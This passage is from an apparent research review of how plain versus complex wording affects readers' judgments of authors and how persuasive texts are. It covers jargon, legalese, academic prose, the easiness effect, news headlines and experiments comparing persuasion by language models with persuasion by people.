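The participants were a narrow group. Their average age was 25, nearly all were or had been university students, and 52 of the 98 had majored in psychology. About three-quarters used forums less than once a month, so they may have had little idea what a normal post looks like.

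Thon and Jucks (2017) had already found part of this pattern in *Believing in Expertise*. They asked 127 people to judge online health advice written in technical or everyday language by authors with or without medical credentials. Technical language lowered ratings of the author's integrity and of the information's credibility. Credentials raised perceived expertise, but their summary of the results mentions no effect of language on it.

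The participants knew that credentials influenced them but didn't realize that technical language did too. If that is typical, we can't learn much about whether jargon puts people off by asking them.

### Two larger experiments on jargon

By 2025, psychologists were treating seeming less expert as a known drawback of avoiding jargon. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025) tested this with 1,192 people, about 12 times as many as Zimmermann and Jucks had. Participants read a text with either more or less jargon and then rated its author.

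Avoiding jargon raised the author's ratings for integrity and benevolence, as in the earlier work, but it didn't lower ratings of expertise. Fick and colleagues describe their experiment as a conceptual replication, meaning that they tested the same idea with different materials, so the materials could explain the different results. Random variation is a less likely explanation, because an experiment comparing two versions with 298 readers each (a quarter of the sample per version) has an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.23, half the size of the expertise effect in the German forum posts.

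Another large experiment from the same year did find that jargon made the source seem more expert. In one of the nine experiments in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025), 1,014 people each read two short explanations of scientific phenomena, one with jargon and one without, and then rated the source's expertise on the topic.

Half the participants read complete explanations, which described the steps between cause and effect. The other half read circular ones, which only restated what they were supposed to explain. One circular explanation of why food waste increases greenhouse gas emissions was "Food waste in landfills undergoes chemical transformations that produce greenhouse gases". The jargon version added, in brackets, that the transformations were hydrolysis and acidogenesis.

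Jargon raised perceived expertise for both kinds of explanation, though more for the circular ones, and made both harder to understand. It raised satisfaction with the circular explanations by 0.80 points out of 7 but had no detectable effect on satisfaction with the complete ones. So adding technical terms to a good explanation can make a writer seem more expert without improving the explanation.

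The expertise result may be inflated because the first question after each explanation was how "jargony" the text was, which drew attention to the jargon before people rated the source. Cruz and Lombrozo dropped this question from a later experiment with 1,012 people. Jargon still made circular explanations more satisfying, even though the terms were invented, but this doesn't directly test the effect on expertise.

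The jargon in the expertise experiment also made the explanations longer. It wasn't strictly needless, because a reader who knows the word "hydrolysis" learns something from it that "chemical transformations" doesn't convey. In three other experiments, with more than 700 people each, Cruz and Lombrozo compared adding jargon with using it to *replace* plain words while keeping the length about the same. Replacing plain words made complete explanations 0.39 points less satisfying, while adding jargon made no detectable difference. They didn't ask about the source's expertise in those experiments, so the benefit of adding technical terms may not extend to replacing plain words with them.

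Cruz and Lombrozo also asked 421 people to rate explanations that other non-specialists had written. Some of the writers had first read a circular explanation with jargon, and only 22% of their explanations kept any of it. The explanations that kept jargon scored 0.92 points higher for quality than explanations by writers whose source text had none. Those that dropped the jargon scored only 0.14 points higher, which was not a significant difference. The 0.92-point difference is large for this research, but writers who remembered terms like "acidogenesis" may also have written better explanations in other ways.

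### How the results compare

| Experiment | Readers | Complex version against plain version | Who seemed more intelligent or expert? | Who seemed more trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thon and Jucks | 127 | Technical against everyday language in health advice | No effect mentioned in their summary | Plain writer |
| Zimmermann and Jucks | 98, mostly students | Greek and Latin medical terms against everyday German | Complex writer | Plain writer |
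| Markowitz, five pairs | 274 | Researchers' summaries against GPT-4's | Complex writer | Plain writer |
| Markowitz, 20 pairs | 250 | Researchers' summaries against GPT-4's | Complex writer | No clear difference |
| Cruz and Lombrozo | 1,014 | Short explanations with and without added jargon | Complex writer | Not measured |
| Fick and colleagues | 1,192 | A text with more or less jargon | No clear difference | Plain writer |

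All three jargon experiments that measured integrity, including one with 1,192 people, found that plain wording raised it. The results of Markowitz's 20-pair experiment leaned the same way. For expertise, the two largest experiments had conflicting results. The jargon experiments therefore suggest that the effect on trust is more dependable than the effect on intelligence, while Markowitz's work on its own suggests the reverse.

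The questions also differed. Markowitz asked directly how intelligent the scientist was. Zimmermann and Jucks used a six-item scale that covered knowledge and training as well as intelligence, and Cruz and Lombrozo asked only about expertise on the topic. A reader can conclude from "acidogenesis" that the writer has studied chemistry without thinking the writer is especially clever. Markowitz's question was therefore the closest to Oppenheimer's, and Markowitz found the smallest effect.

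None of the experiments in the table found that complex wording made an author seem less intelligent or less expert. The closest support for the 2006 result comes from *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*, an experiment on a different kind of showy writing. Readers rated the enthusiastic author of a health forum post as less expert and more manipulative than a neutral one, and found the message less credible. The researchers had expected enthusiasm to make the author seem more trustworthy. So lay readers do sometimes judge a writer to be less expert because of style, but enthusiasm is different from complexity, and an enthusiastic post can be very easy to read.

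Oppenheimer's claim about needless long words remains largely untested with ordinary readers. His students mostly judged people or texts whose quality was in doubt, and some of the long words were wrong. In the later experiments, writers generally used technical terms correctly, and readers usually had good reason to think the writer knew the subject. A large experiment would test the claim much more directly if an unknown writer used "utilize" and "endeavor" correctly but unnecessarily.

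Most research on plain language isn't designed to test how readers judge the author. Kerwer, Stoll and colleagues (2021), in *How to Put It Plainly*, ran two trials of plain-language summaries of psychology research, with 2,288 and 2,211 people of varied ages and educational backgrounds. The main outcomes were how accessible and useful readers found the summaries and what they learned from them.

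Kerwer and colleagues tested a compromise between jargon and plain wording, which was to keep technical terms but add a glossary. They compared these summaries with ones that left terms such as "secure attachment" unexplained and ones that replaced them with everyday phrases such as "feeling safe in relationships". Explaining or replacing the terms worked better than leaving them unexplained. A glossary might let an author keep the appearance of expertise without losing readers' trust, and researchers could test this by adding a few questions about the author to a similar trial.

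## Do teachers, lawyers and academics reward plain or complex writing?

People who judge writing professionally should be harder to impress with long words than ordinary readers, because they know their field's jargon and can often tell whether there is any substance behind it. Lawyers and judges seem to prefer plain wording, at least when the alternative is extreme legalese, the wordy and archaic style of many legal documents. In one small experiment, academics thought less of research when its conclusions were in very easy English, but didn't think more of it when the wording was harder than usual. Markers tend to give higher scores to essays with rarer words, though this may be because better writers know more words.

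### Marks for student essays

In *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality*, McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy (2010) used Coh-Metrix, a text-analysis program, to look for features that distinguished the better essays in a set that experts had graded on a standard rubric. High-scoring essays tended to have more varied vocabulary, rarer words and more complex sentences. Measures of cohesion (how clearly the parts of a text connect) didn't predict the scores, although good connections usually make a text easier to follow.

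The three features that did predict scores predicted them only weakly. *Natural language processing in an intelligent writing strategy tutoring system*, a later study with a larger sample, found that they accounted for only 6% of the variation in scores. Using all three to predict an essay's score would typically reduce the error by about 3% compared with guessing the average score every time.

In *Linguistic microfeatures to predict L2 writing proficiency*, Crossley, Kyle and colleagues analysed 480 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. They found six features that explained far more of the variation in scores, 60% among essays they had set aside for testing. But they also considered features such as length, relevance and rhetorical style, so the higher figure doesn't mean that TOEFL markers care ten times as much about rare words. A language test is also meant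 to measure command of English, so its markers have good reason to reward a large vocabulary.

Neither result shows that a student would get a better mark by choosing rarer words. A student who uses rare words correctly has probably read a lot, and probably also argues better and makes fewer grammatical mistakes. A marker could ignore vocabulary completely and still give that student a higher mark. A simple model shows how much this could matter:

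correlation between rare words and marks = *d* + *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the correlation between students' writing skill and the rarity of their words, *b* is the effect of skill on marks among essays with equally rare words, and *d* is the effect of rare words on marks among equally skilled students. Both effects are in standard deviations.

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5 and rare words have no effect of their own, the correlation is 0.25. Rare words then appear to explain about 6% of the variation in marks, as much as all three features did in the larger sample. If rare words lower marks a little, with *d* at −0.1, the correlation is still positive, at 0.15. So real essays could show a positive correlation even if Oppenheimer was right that needless long words hurt the writer.

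Swapping words within one essay solves this problem, because the argument and the facts stay the same. But the swaps can introduce errors. The replacements in Oppenheimer's first experiment were often wrong, whereas students mostly choose words they know how to use. Neither kind of study tests the choice a student faces between two correct words when one is longer. A better test would have a skilled writer produce two fluent versions of each essay, one plain and one complex, to be graded by different teachers.

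### Judges and legalese

Benson and Kessler (1987), in *Legalese v. Plain English*, took two short passages from documents that lawyers had filed in California courts and rewrote them in plain English. They gave the original legalese to half of their participants and the plain versions to the other half. The participants were 10 judges and 33 research attorneys (lawyers who help judges analyse the arguments), all from the Court of Appeal in Los Angeles (Benson, 1989, *Plain English Comes to Court*).

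One of the originals was a 78-word sentence that called faulty jury instructions a "compound proposition, fully capable of disjunctive answer". The plain version, two sentences totaling 53 words, explained that the judge had told the jury to affirm or deny a single statement containing more than one element of the crime.

By large margins, people who read the legalese called the passages or their writers unpersuasive, ineffective and incomprehensible. They also inferred that the writers didn't come from a prestigious law firm. Each group had only about 21 people, so a difference in average ratings had to be at least about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The true effects were therefore probably large, although studies this small tend to exaggerate them.

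The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from simpler wording, though Benson thinks that writing style was the only likely cause. The plain versions also made the arguments more explicit. The plain passage about the jury states that the defendant had a right to be acquitted if he was innocent of any one element, which readers of the original have to work out for themselves. The other plain passage ends by claiming a right to a rehearing, while its original ends by claiming a right "to prevail in respect of the ratification theory".

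A later study of judges suggests that plain wording can be too casual. The appellate lawyer Sean Flammer also found that judges preferred plain English to legalese, but a more informal plain version did 8% worse than the standard plain version. Several judges' comments led him to suspect that the informal version had too many contractions, such as "don't".

Many of these researchers were campaigning for plain language. Benson was trying to persuade lawyers to change their habits, and Kimble (2013), in *You Think Anybody Likes Legalese?*, calls plain language "a just cause" while looking back on his own 1987 survey about legalese. Their campaigning doesn't make their results wrong, but campaigners who write both versions of a passage may put more care into the one they like.

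Records from real cases avoid that bias, but the results are less consistent. Austin Lawyer's *Readability of Briefs* describes two studies of appellate briefs (written arguments submitted on appeal) that reached different conclusions. One covered nearly every brief submitted to the US Supreme Court between 1969 and 2004. These studies have the same problem as the essay correlations, since a skilled lawyer may both write clearly and choose stronger cases. The strength of the case should matter much more to a judge than sentence length.

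### Lawyers and simplified contracts

The best evidence on lawyers comes from two experiments that Martínez, Mollica and Gibson published in 2023, after registering their plans in advance. In one, according to Cosmos, 102 lawyers rated contract extracts. Some received an extract in legalese, and others received a simplified version with the same meaning.

The lawyers rated the simplified contracts higher for overall quality and were more willing to hire the person who wrote them. Martínez and colleagues wanted to know why lawyers still write legalese. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* lists several popular explanations, and the two experiments tested a prediction of each.

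| Why lawyers might write legalese | What lawyers should do if this is right | What the lawyers did |
|---|---|---|
| To impress other lawyers | Prefer to hire the author of the legalese | Preferred to hire the author of the simplified version |
| To satisfy clients or justify high fees | Expect clients to sign the legalese more readily | Expected clients to sign the simplified version more readily |
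| To be precise | Rate the legalese as more enforceable | Rated both as equally enforceable |
| Because they don't notice that it is difficult | Understand both versions equally well | Understood and remembered less of the legalese |

Martínez and colleagues concluded that lawyers write legalese mainly out of convenience and tradition. Contract lawyers reuse old templates because this saves time and seems less risky than starting again. This is plausible, but much of its support comes from ruling out alternatives, and the list of alternatives was incomplete. For example, lawyers might lack the time or authority to change a template, or might never have considered that a contract could be worded differently.

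*Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* (Adams, 2023) contains the most detailed criticism. Adams wrote a style manual for contracts and dislikes legalese himself, but he thinks the experiment made legalese too easy to reject. The extract he examined contains "scienter", "inter se" and "hereinbefore". He searched the contracts that companies filed with the US financial regulator over 60 days and found these words in only 13, 21 and 201 of them respectively. The more ordinary legal word "hereunder" appeared in more than 9,000.

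Adams also thought the "simple" extract was still legalese. If the other extracts were similar, the experiment compared bizarre contract language with normal contract language. That would make the result less relevant to a lawyer deciding whether to simplify a typical contract. It would still be evidence against the idea that lawyers admire complexity for its own sake.

His objection to the question about enforceability is less convincing. He argues that two versions with the same meaning must be equally enforceable, so asking about it is like asking whether the earth is flat. But the question was a reasonable way to check whether lawyers wrongly believe that archaic wording protects their clients, a belief that would give them a reason to keep it.

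Gibson told MIT News that the lawyers "overwhelmingly always wanted plain English". This goes a little beyond the experiment, in which each lawyer rated only one of the two versions. Many lawyers could also like legalese even if lawyers on average prefer plain English, and Adams says he has met plenty who do. But seeing only one version would have made it harder for the lawyers to guess which style the researchers hoped they would favour, which makes the ratings more trustworthy in that respect.

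### Academics and the "Dr Fox" hypothesis

Academics are the group most often accused of admiring what they can't understand. In an experiment in the early 1970s, an actor using the name Dr Fox lectured to 55 psychiatrists, social workers, educators and others about game theory in medical education. He knew nothing about the subject, and his lecture consisted of double talk and contradictions. His listeners described it as clear and stimulating, and none realized it was nonsense.

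Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, named a hypothesis after this actor. He suggested that when experts can't understand a communication from a legitimate source in their own field, they will think more highly of the author, partly to justify the time they have spent on it. The lecture only weakly supports this, because the audience thought they had understood it and may just have enjoyed a good performance.

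Armstrong first tested the hypothesis on 10 management journals. For reading difficulty, he used existing scores on Flesch's formula, based on 40 samples of 100 words from each journal. For prestige, he asked 20 academics, more than half of them from his own university, to rank or rate the journals. The correlation between difficulty and prestige was 0.67. After a statistical correction for the small sample, difficulty explained only 13% of the variation in prestige.

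Much of this correlation depends on the two journals at the extremes. *Administrative Science Quarterly* was the most prestigious and the hardest to read, with a Flesch score of 20.2, while *Supervisory Management* was the least prestigious and the easiest, at 54.3. Without *Supervisory Management*, the correlation recomputed from Armstrong's figures is 0.48, which is not statistically significant with nine journals. Without both journals, it is 0.21. *Harvard Business Review*, which ranked second for prestige, was easier to read than *Business Horizons*, which ranked eighth.

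Journals also differ in their subjects and readers, so a journal's prestige may have nothing to do with its prose. For example, a research journal may be both harder to read and more prestigious than a magazine for supervisors because it publishes original research. Armstrong designed a second test to deal with this problem.

He took the conclusions of four published management papers, one of them his own, and wrote an easier version of each by cutting unnecessary words, replacing difficult ones and splitting long sentences. For two of the papers he also wrote a harder version by doing the reverse. Thirty-two management professors from three universities each read one version of each of the four passages and rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7. He didn't tell them who had written the papers or which journals had published them. More than 87% of the professors had refereed papers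 for journals.

He measured difficulty with the Gunning Fog Index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A text with 20 words per sentence and 15% long words has an index of 0.4 × (20 + 15) = 14. Armstrong gives the *Wall Street Journal* an index of 13.

| Subject of the paper | Easy version (Fog 8–10) | Original (Fog 14–17) | Harder version (Fog 21–22) |
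|---|---|---|---|
| Retail growth | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Payments for answering mail surveys | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Marketing professional services | 3.5 | 3.6 | – |
| Queues | 2.9 | 4.6 | – |

The professors rated the easy versions as significantly less competent than the originals. The average gap was about 0.8 points, or about 0.5 without the paper on queues. Each version had only about 11 or 16 readers, so the gaps for individual passages are very imprecise.

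Professors rated the harder versions slightly *lower* than the originals, though they should have rated them highest if unintelligible writing impressed them. Armstrong called the support he found for the Dr Fox hypothesis "modest", but later writers have been less careful. An article published by Binghamton University, for example, calls his data on the benefits of baffling writing "compelling".

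Rewriting may have damaged both the easy and the hard versions, because the original authors chose their words to fit their findings. Armstrong made the easy versions mostly by cutting adverbs and adjectives, and a word like "probably" can be important in a research conclusion. But rewriting alone doesn't explain the pattern well. For the two papers with three versions, he raised the Fog Index about as much as he lowered it, yet the easy versions lost more than twice as many points as the hard ones.

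*Readability and Prestige in Scientific Journals* (Armstrong, 1989) proposes a threshold instead. On this view, writing that is too easy doesn't look scientific and makes the author seem less competent, but once the wording is difficult enough, making it harder has no further benefit. This fits Armstrong's results better than the original hypothesis did, but he proposed it after seeing those results, so they can't also serve as a test of it.

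If the threshold exists, Armstrong didn't locate it precisely, because he tested no passages with a Fog Index between 10.2, the hardest of the easy versions, and 14.0, the easiest original. All the easy versions were easier to read than the *Wall Street Journal* and much easier than any of the journals. An academic who cuts a paper's Fog Index from 20 to 15 has no reason to fear the penalty that Armstrong found.

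In 1989, Armstrong replied to Hartley, Trueman and Meadows, who had reviewed the evidence on journals and considered it weak. Their average correlation between readability and prestige was −0.05, with a negative number meaning that harder-to-read journals had more prestige. They gave larger samples more weight, whereas Armstrong counted every sample equally and got −0.24. He then suggested leaving out the economics journals, because their readability scores were unreliable, and got −0.39. Each choice is defensible, but the result isn't secure, because it ranges from almost no correlation to a moderate one depending on the method.

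Armstrong originally studied management, economics, sociology and psychology journals, but his 1980 article covered only management. He calculated that the combined result of the studies before Hartley and colleagues' work wasn't statistically significant. It became significant on a one-sided test when he added the new evidence.

He also cites Tracy and Lee (1984), who extended his passage experiment and found that master's students in business rated research as more competent when the passages were more difficult. That result was much stronger statistically (p < .001). The students were still learning what academic writing looks like and were not reviewers, so the result may be better evidence of how non-experts see academic prose than of how reviewers do.

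Academics say that they value clarity. Armstrong asked eight members of professional societies in management science, and all agreed that clear writing helps a paper get published. Sword (2009) found a "startling gap" between what most academics describe as stylish writing and what researchers in education publish. This gap could exist even if academics don't reward bad prose, because writing clearly takes time. Armstrong's colleagues told him that it was a poor use of his time.

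### Expertise and convention

Complex wording makes contracts harder to follow even for lawyers. In the other experiment by Martínez and colleagues, 105 US lawyers read contract extracts and answered questions about them. Like non-lawyers, they understood and remembered less when the extracts were in legalese. Expertise helped somewhat, since lawyers recalled just over half of the content of the plain English extracts and non-lawyers recalled 45%.

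Experts can also notice problems with simplified text that other readers miss. *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* used a language model to simplify surgical consent forms from Korean hospitals. The new forms had shorter sentences and fewer difficult words, but expert evaluators rated them 0.37 points lower on their descriptions of the risks and 0.50 points lower on overall impression. Ratings for the descriptions of benefits and alternative treatments didn't change significantly. The experts were probably objecting to missing or vaguer information rather than to short words. That is a good reason to prefer the original forms, but patients who don't already know the risks couldn't have noticed what was missing.

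Convention affects how people write. In a 2024 experiment by Martínez and colleagues, non-lawyers who were asked to write laws produced legalese without any training in it. *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is*, Adams's critique of the experiment, gives figures showing that centre-embedding was about twice as common in the laws as in the comparison texts (54.6% against 25.7%). Martínez's team told MIT News that legalese conveys authority, just as archaic words and rhymes make a magic spell sound powerful.

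But people can follow a convention that their readers don't reward. Lawyers write legalese, yet they were less willing to hire someone who had written it. Professional readers who did enforce a convention mostly objected to writing that was too casual or too easy, such as a brief full of contractions or a research conclusion written more simply than a newspaper. Professionals probably risk little by cutting needless complexity, provided they keep a formal tone and the technical content.

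## Does plain wording persuade better?

Plain wording probably helps persuade ordinary readers of scientific claims. In a series of experiments, they agreed more with a claim when they could easily understand the argument for it. It is less clear whether plain wording changes what people do. Language models have also matched or beaten human persuaders with text that was harder to read.

Persuasion can mean that a reader believes a claim, trusts their own judgment of it instead of asking an expert, or acts on it. A reader can do one of these without the others. For example, someone can believe that a vaccine works but still want a doctor's opinion and never get vaccinated. A reader can also admire an author without being persuaded in any of these ways, as when a judge enjoys a plain brief but rules against it.

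### The easiness effect

When a scientific text is easy to understand, non-specialists accept its claims more readily and feel less need to consult an expert. Psychologists call this the "easiness effect".

*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes the original experiment, from 2012, in which participants read arguments for claims about the causes of medical problems. Each argument had one version full of technical terms and another that translated them into familiar words. After reading the easy version, participants agreed more with the claim, felt more confident in their judgment of it and were less interested in asking an expert. A 2017 study found a similar pattern with real articles, comparing journalism for the public with reports for specialists.

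Researchers in this field usually treat the added confidence readers gain from plain wording as a mistake. A reader who understands an explanation of how a drug works still doesn't know whether the author left out failed trials.

Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, give two possible explanations. Readers may conclude from an easy text that the subject itself is easy, and so overestimate their ability to judge it. Or they may take processing fluency as a sign that the claim is familiar and true.

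### The 2021 experiment on prior beliefs

Most of the early experiments used invented claims so that readers would have no prior opinion. Scharrer and colleagues instead studied readers who already had opinions about climate change. They recruited 66 students at German universities, excluding those in related sciences, and kept only those who strongly believed that humans are the main cause and strongly doubted that nature is. After they also dropped four students for technical problems, 43 remained.

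Each student read four texts of about 240 words. Two gave human causes (methane emissions and deforestation), which fitted the students' beliefs, and two gave natural causes (the sun's activity and the earth's orbit), which contradicted them. One text of each kind was easy and the other was full of technical terms and abbreviations. Every text stated its claim in simple language, so students could tell equally well in the easy and technical texts whether they agreed with it. They gave all ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

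| Average rating | Fits beliefs, easy text | Fits beliefs, difficult text | Contradicts beliefs, easy text | Contradicts beliefs, difficult text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before reading | 5.58 | 5.30 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| Agreement after reading | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Confidence in own judgment | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

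Overall, students found the authors of easy texts more credible, by 4.33 to 3.49. Nearly all of that advantage came from texts that fitted their beliefs, where the gap was 1.45 points. For texts that contradicted them, it was 0.24 points and not statistically significant. Confidence and the wish for an expert followed the same pattern. (The paper's results section describes the expert finding backwards at one point, but its averages and discussion agree with the table.)

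Scharrer and colleagues conclude that how easy a text is to understand affects readers only when the text agrees with what they already believe. They suggest that a text that contradicts readers' beliefs reminds them how little they know, much as a difficult text does.

The evidence that easy wording helps only writers of welcome texts is weak. With 43 students, the experiment could reliably detect only medium or large effects, as the researchers acknowledge. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.24-point credibility gap, calculated from their test statistic, runs from about −0.3 to 0.8. Easy wording could therefore have helped writers of unwelcome texts by a fair amount without the experiment detecting it.

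The agreement ratings cast more doubt on the conclusion. After reading, agreement was higher for the easy texts than for the difficult ones, by 0.84 points for welcome claims and 0.21 for unwelcome ones, but the students given each version had already differed in their agreement before reading. Measured as change from the first rating, the advantage of easy wording was almost the same for welcome claims (0.56 points) as for unwelcome ones (0.46). The paper's own tests also showed that easy and difficult texts changed agreement by significantly different amounts (p = .021), with no significant evidence that this difference depended on prior belief.

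The easy texts didn't change believers' agreement with the welcome claims, but the difficult ones lowered it by half a point, so at least in this case, plain wording prevented a loss of agreement.

Scharrer and colleagues contrast their results with a 2017 experiment by Goldberg and Carmichael, in which simple language made people more favourable to policies that fitted their politics and less favourable to opposing ones. One explanation is that simple language helped people notice whether a policy fitted their politics. If so, plain wording can lose a writer support by helping readers understand a proposal they would object to.

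### Simple summaries in animated videos

Salzmann and colleagues tested the easiness effect with videos and a larger group. They turned four psychology papers into cartoons of about two minutes, making one from each paper's scientific abstract and another from its plain-language summary. Each of 179 students, none of them studying psychology, watched either the four abstract cartoons or the four plain-language ones.

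Students who saw the plain versions rated the summaries as more trustworthy (5.16 out of 7, against 4.56) and felt better able to judge whether the study was sound (3.52 against 3.11). Both averages on the second question are below the middle of the scale, so even students who saw the plain versions tended to doubt that they could evaluate the research.

There was no significant difference in whether students felt able to decide without more information (3.14 against 2.92). Students who saw the plain versions were just as interested in finding out more, for example by getting the full paper. An earlier experiment with written summaries found more interest in the full paper after a plain version. The evidence that easy science seems more credible is therefore stronger than the evidence that it stops people from looking further.

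About half the students first watched a 4.5-minute video that explained the easiness effect and how to resist it. The video had no detectable effect on any of these ratings. It may have been too short, or students at home may not have paid attention.

The cartoons differed in more than wording. The plain ones were slightly longer, had simpler pictures and left out statistical terms. They also followed the summaries that the papers' authors had written for the public, which tend to give more space to why the research matters.

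### Headlines, forms and court dates

The largest field experiments on simple wording tested news headlines. *Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) analysed 7,371 tests by the *Washington Post* and 22,664 by Upworthy, a site for uplifting stories. In each test, the site randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and recorded how often they clicked each one. The researchers scored each headline's simplicity from its length, its readability score, how common its words were and how formal its style was.

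Simpler headlines got more clicks, but the relationship was tiny. The correlation between the difference in simplicity and the difference in clicks was 0.055 at the *Post*, where simplicity explained about 0.3% of the variation, and 0.022 at Upworthy, where it explained about 0.05%. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, found no significant effect of readability in their pilot data and then predicted that more readable headlines would do worse.

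Tiny effects can matter to a large newspaper. Shulman and colleagues calculate that raising the click rate from 2.0% to 2.1% would bring the *Post* more than 200,000 extra readers in a month, though they chose those percentages as an illustration and didn't measure that gain.

The headlines also differed in more than complexity. Editors wrote them to compete with each other, so a simpler headline might also have made the story sound more interesting. The results held up when the researchers adjusted for content, but the adjustment could only remove differences that their measures picked up.

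In a follow-up experiment, 524 people saw a list of 10 headlines and chose which story they would read. When the headlines being tested were simple, 69% of people picked one of them, compared with 44% when they were complex. People were also better at recognizing phrases from the simple headlines a few minutes later. Professional writers, about half of them current or former journalists, were no more likely to choose the simple headlines and no better at recognizing phrases from them. They also did no better than chance at guessing which of two *Post* headlines had won its test, averaging about three correct answers out of six.

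Clicks are poor evidence of persuasion. A person clicks before reading the article, so the click can't show whether the article convinced them, and people click even on claims they find absurd. Clicks also miss anyone persuaded by the headline alone. According to *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a study of training in spotting clickbait, only 40% of news readers go beyond the headline, and a misleading headline can affect what they think about the subject.

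Other field experiments measured more consequential actions. Shulman and colleagues cite studies in which simpler documents, disclosures and applications made people more likely to appear in court, sign up for insurance or submit government forms. These are better evidence of action than clicks, but they often tested more than wording. The study of student aid forms, for example, also tested practical help with the application. Plain wording in instructions like these can also work by telling people what to do, without changing their minds. A defendant might appear in court simply because the summons made the date clear.

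### Arguments written by language models

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans, though results varied a great deal between studies. Since models' arguments are often harder to read than people's, this suggests that difficult wording doesn't always make a text less persuasive.

*Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) compared the wording of arguments written by people and by Claude 3 Opus, using data from an experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Participants rated how strongly they agreed with a claim, such as that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. They then read an argument for it by a person or by the model, and rated their agreement again. The two kinds of argument shifted agreement by about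 the same amount.

Claude's arguments needed about one more year of schooling to read, according to a formula related to Flesch's (grade 13.3 against 12.2). They also scored higher on lexical diversity (111 against 103), which Carrasco-Farré calls lexical complexity. A text that used 111 different words equally often would score 111, however short or common those words were.

His tests covered 1,194 responses to a smaller number of arguments. Claude wrote four arguments for each of 56 claims, 224 in all, and these drew 672 of the responses. Each argument therefore seems to have been counted three times, which makes the statistics look more certain than they are. The differences in wording are large enough to remain after a correction for this.

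The bigger limitation is that equal persuasiveness doesn't show that wording had no effect. Claude also used more moral language, such as "dignity" and "suffering". As Carrasco-Farré points out, difficult wording may have hurt its arguments while moral language helped them. He had the change in agreement for each response, so he could have checked whether harder-to-read arguments persuaded less, but he compared only the two groups of texts.

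Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, looked for features that explained persuasion. People took a 10-question quiz, with a reward for correct answers, while chatting with a partner who tried to steer them towards a particular answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who also earned money for succeeding. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

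Quiz takers gave the answer their partner wanted 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9% when it was a human. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, against 14 for the humans, and its language was harder to read (grade 8.2 against 3.5). But grade 8 is still easy reading for an adult, and the human partners were typing fragments of chat, so this result is weak evidence about complex wording such as that in a contract or a scientific abstract.

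The researchers then tested whether five features could account for Claude's advantage: length, emotional tone, hedges such as "maybe", words of high degree such as "deeply", and words of extreme certainty such as "completely". When they tested all five together, only extreme certainty clearly accounted for part of the advantage, about 1.4 points of a gap of roughly 8. Length may matter more, since its estimate was 4.8 points, but that estimate was so imprecise that the true figure could be zero.

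Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's more sophisticated language may have made it seem more expert. This is a guess, because the five features didn't include readability or word difficulty. The analysis was also exploratory. A second model, DeepSeek v3, used words of extreme certainty more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

The certainty expressed in model writing also varies. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), articles by language models were harder to read than those by people but expressed somewhat less certainty.

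### Information or wording?

When language models' arguments are compared with people's, differences in content can obscure the effect of wording. For example, a model that writes five times as much as a person can also give five times as many reasons. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion by language models, describes one study in which the models' arguments were less readable than people's and another in which they were more logical and factual. If both findings hold generally, better content could be making up for less readable wording.

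Several results suggest that content matters a lot to persuasion. Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2024), in *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, asked people to judge arguments that models had written in different styles, and the judges markedly preferred those based on knowledge. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, reads two other experiments, including one on the 2024 US presidential election, as showing that evidence and argument were the crucial factor. Argyle et al. (2025) found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor letting the reader discuss it with the model persuaded people much more than one generic message. That makes the message's content a more likely source of the effect.

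This evidence doesn't separate the effect of wording from the effect of content. Breum and colleagues' judges said which arguments seemed persuasive, but those may not be the arguments that would change their minds. Researchers who sort arguments by strategy after the fact also can't rule out that the factual ones were clearer.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that a language model outperformed people at writing short appeals for donations. Length alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the model's appeals averaged about 36 words, compared with 39 for academically trained writers and 30 for lay writers.

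To separate the effect of wording from that of information, researchers could write a plain and a complex version of one argument, with the same facts, and measure readers' beliefs before and after. Scharrer and colleagues did roughly this, but their design doesn't fully separate the two. A student who doesn't know the technical terms in an argument about methane understands the claim but not the reasons for it. Readers therefore understood more of the information in the easy version, even though both versions contained the same facts.

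Part of the easiness effect may be reasonable, because an argument gives readers much more reason to believe its conclusion if they understand it. The students' explanations fit this. When justifying their judgments, about a third of those who read a difficult text mentioned how hard it was to understand, while far fewer readers of an easy text mentioned that it was clear.

A better test would vary the quality of the argument as well as the wording. If plain wording made good arguments more persuasive and bad ones less persuasive, readers would be using their better understanding of the argument to judge it. If it made both more persuasive by the same amount, they would be treating ease of reading as evidence that the argument was good.

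### Agreement that the evidence doesn't earn

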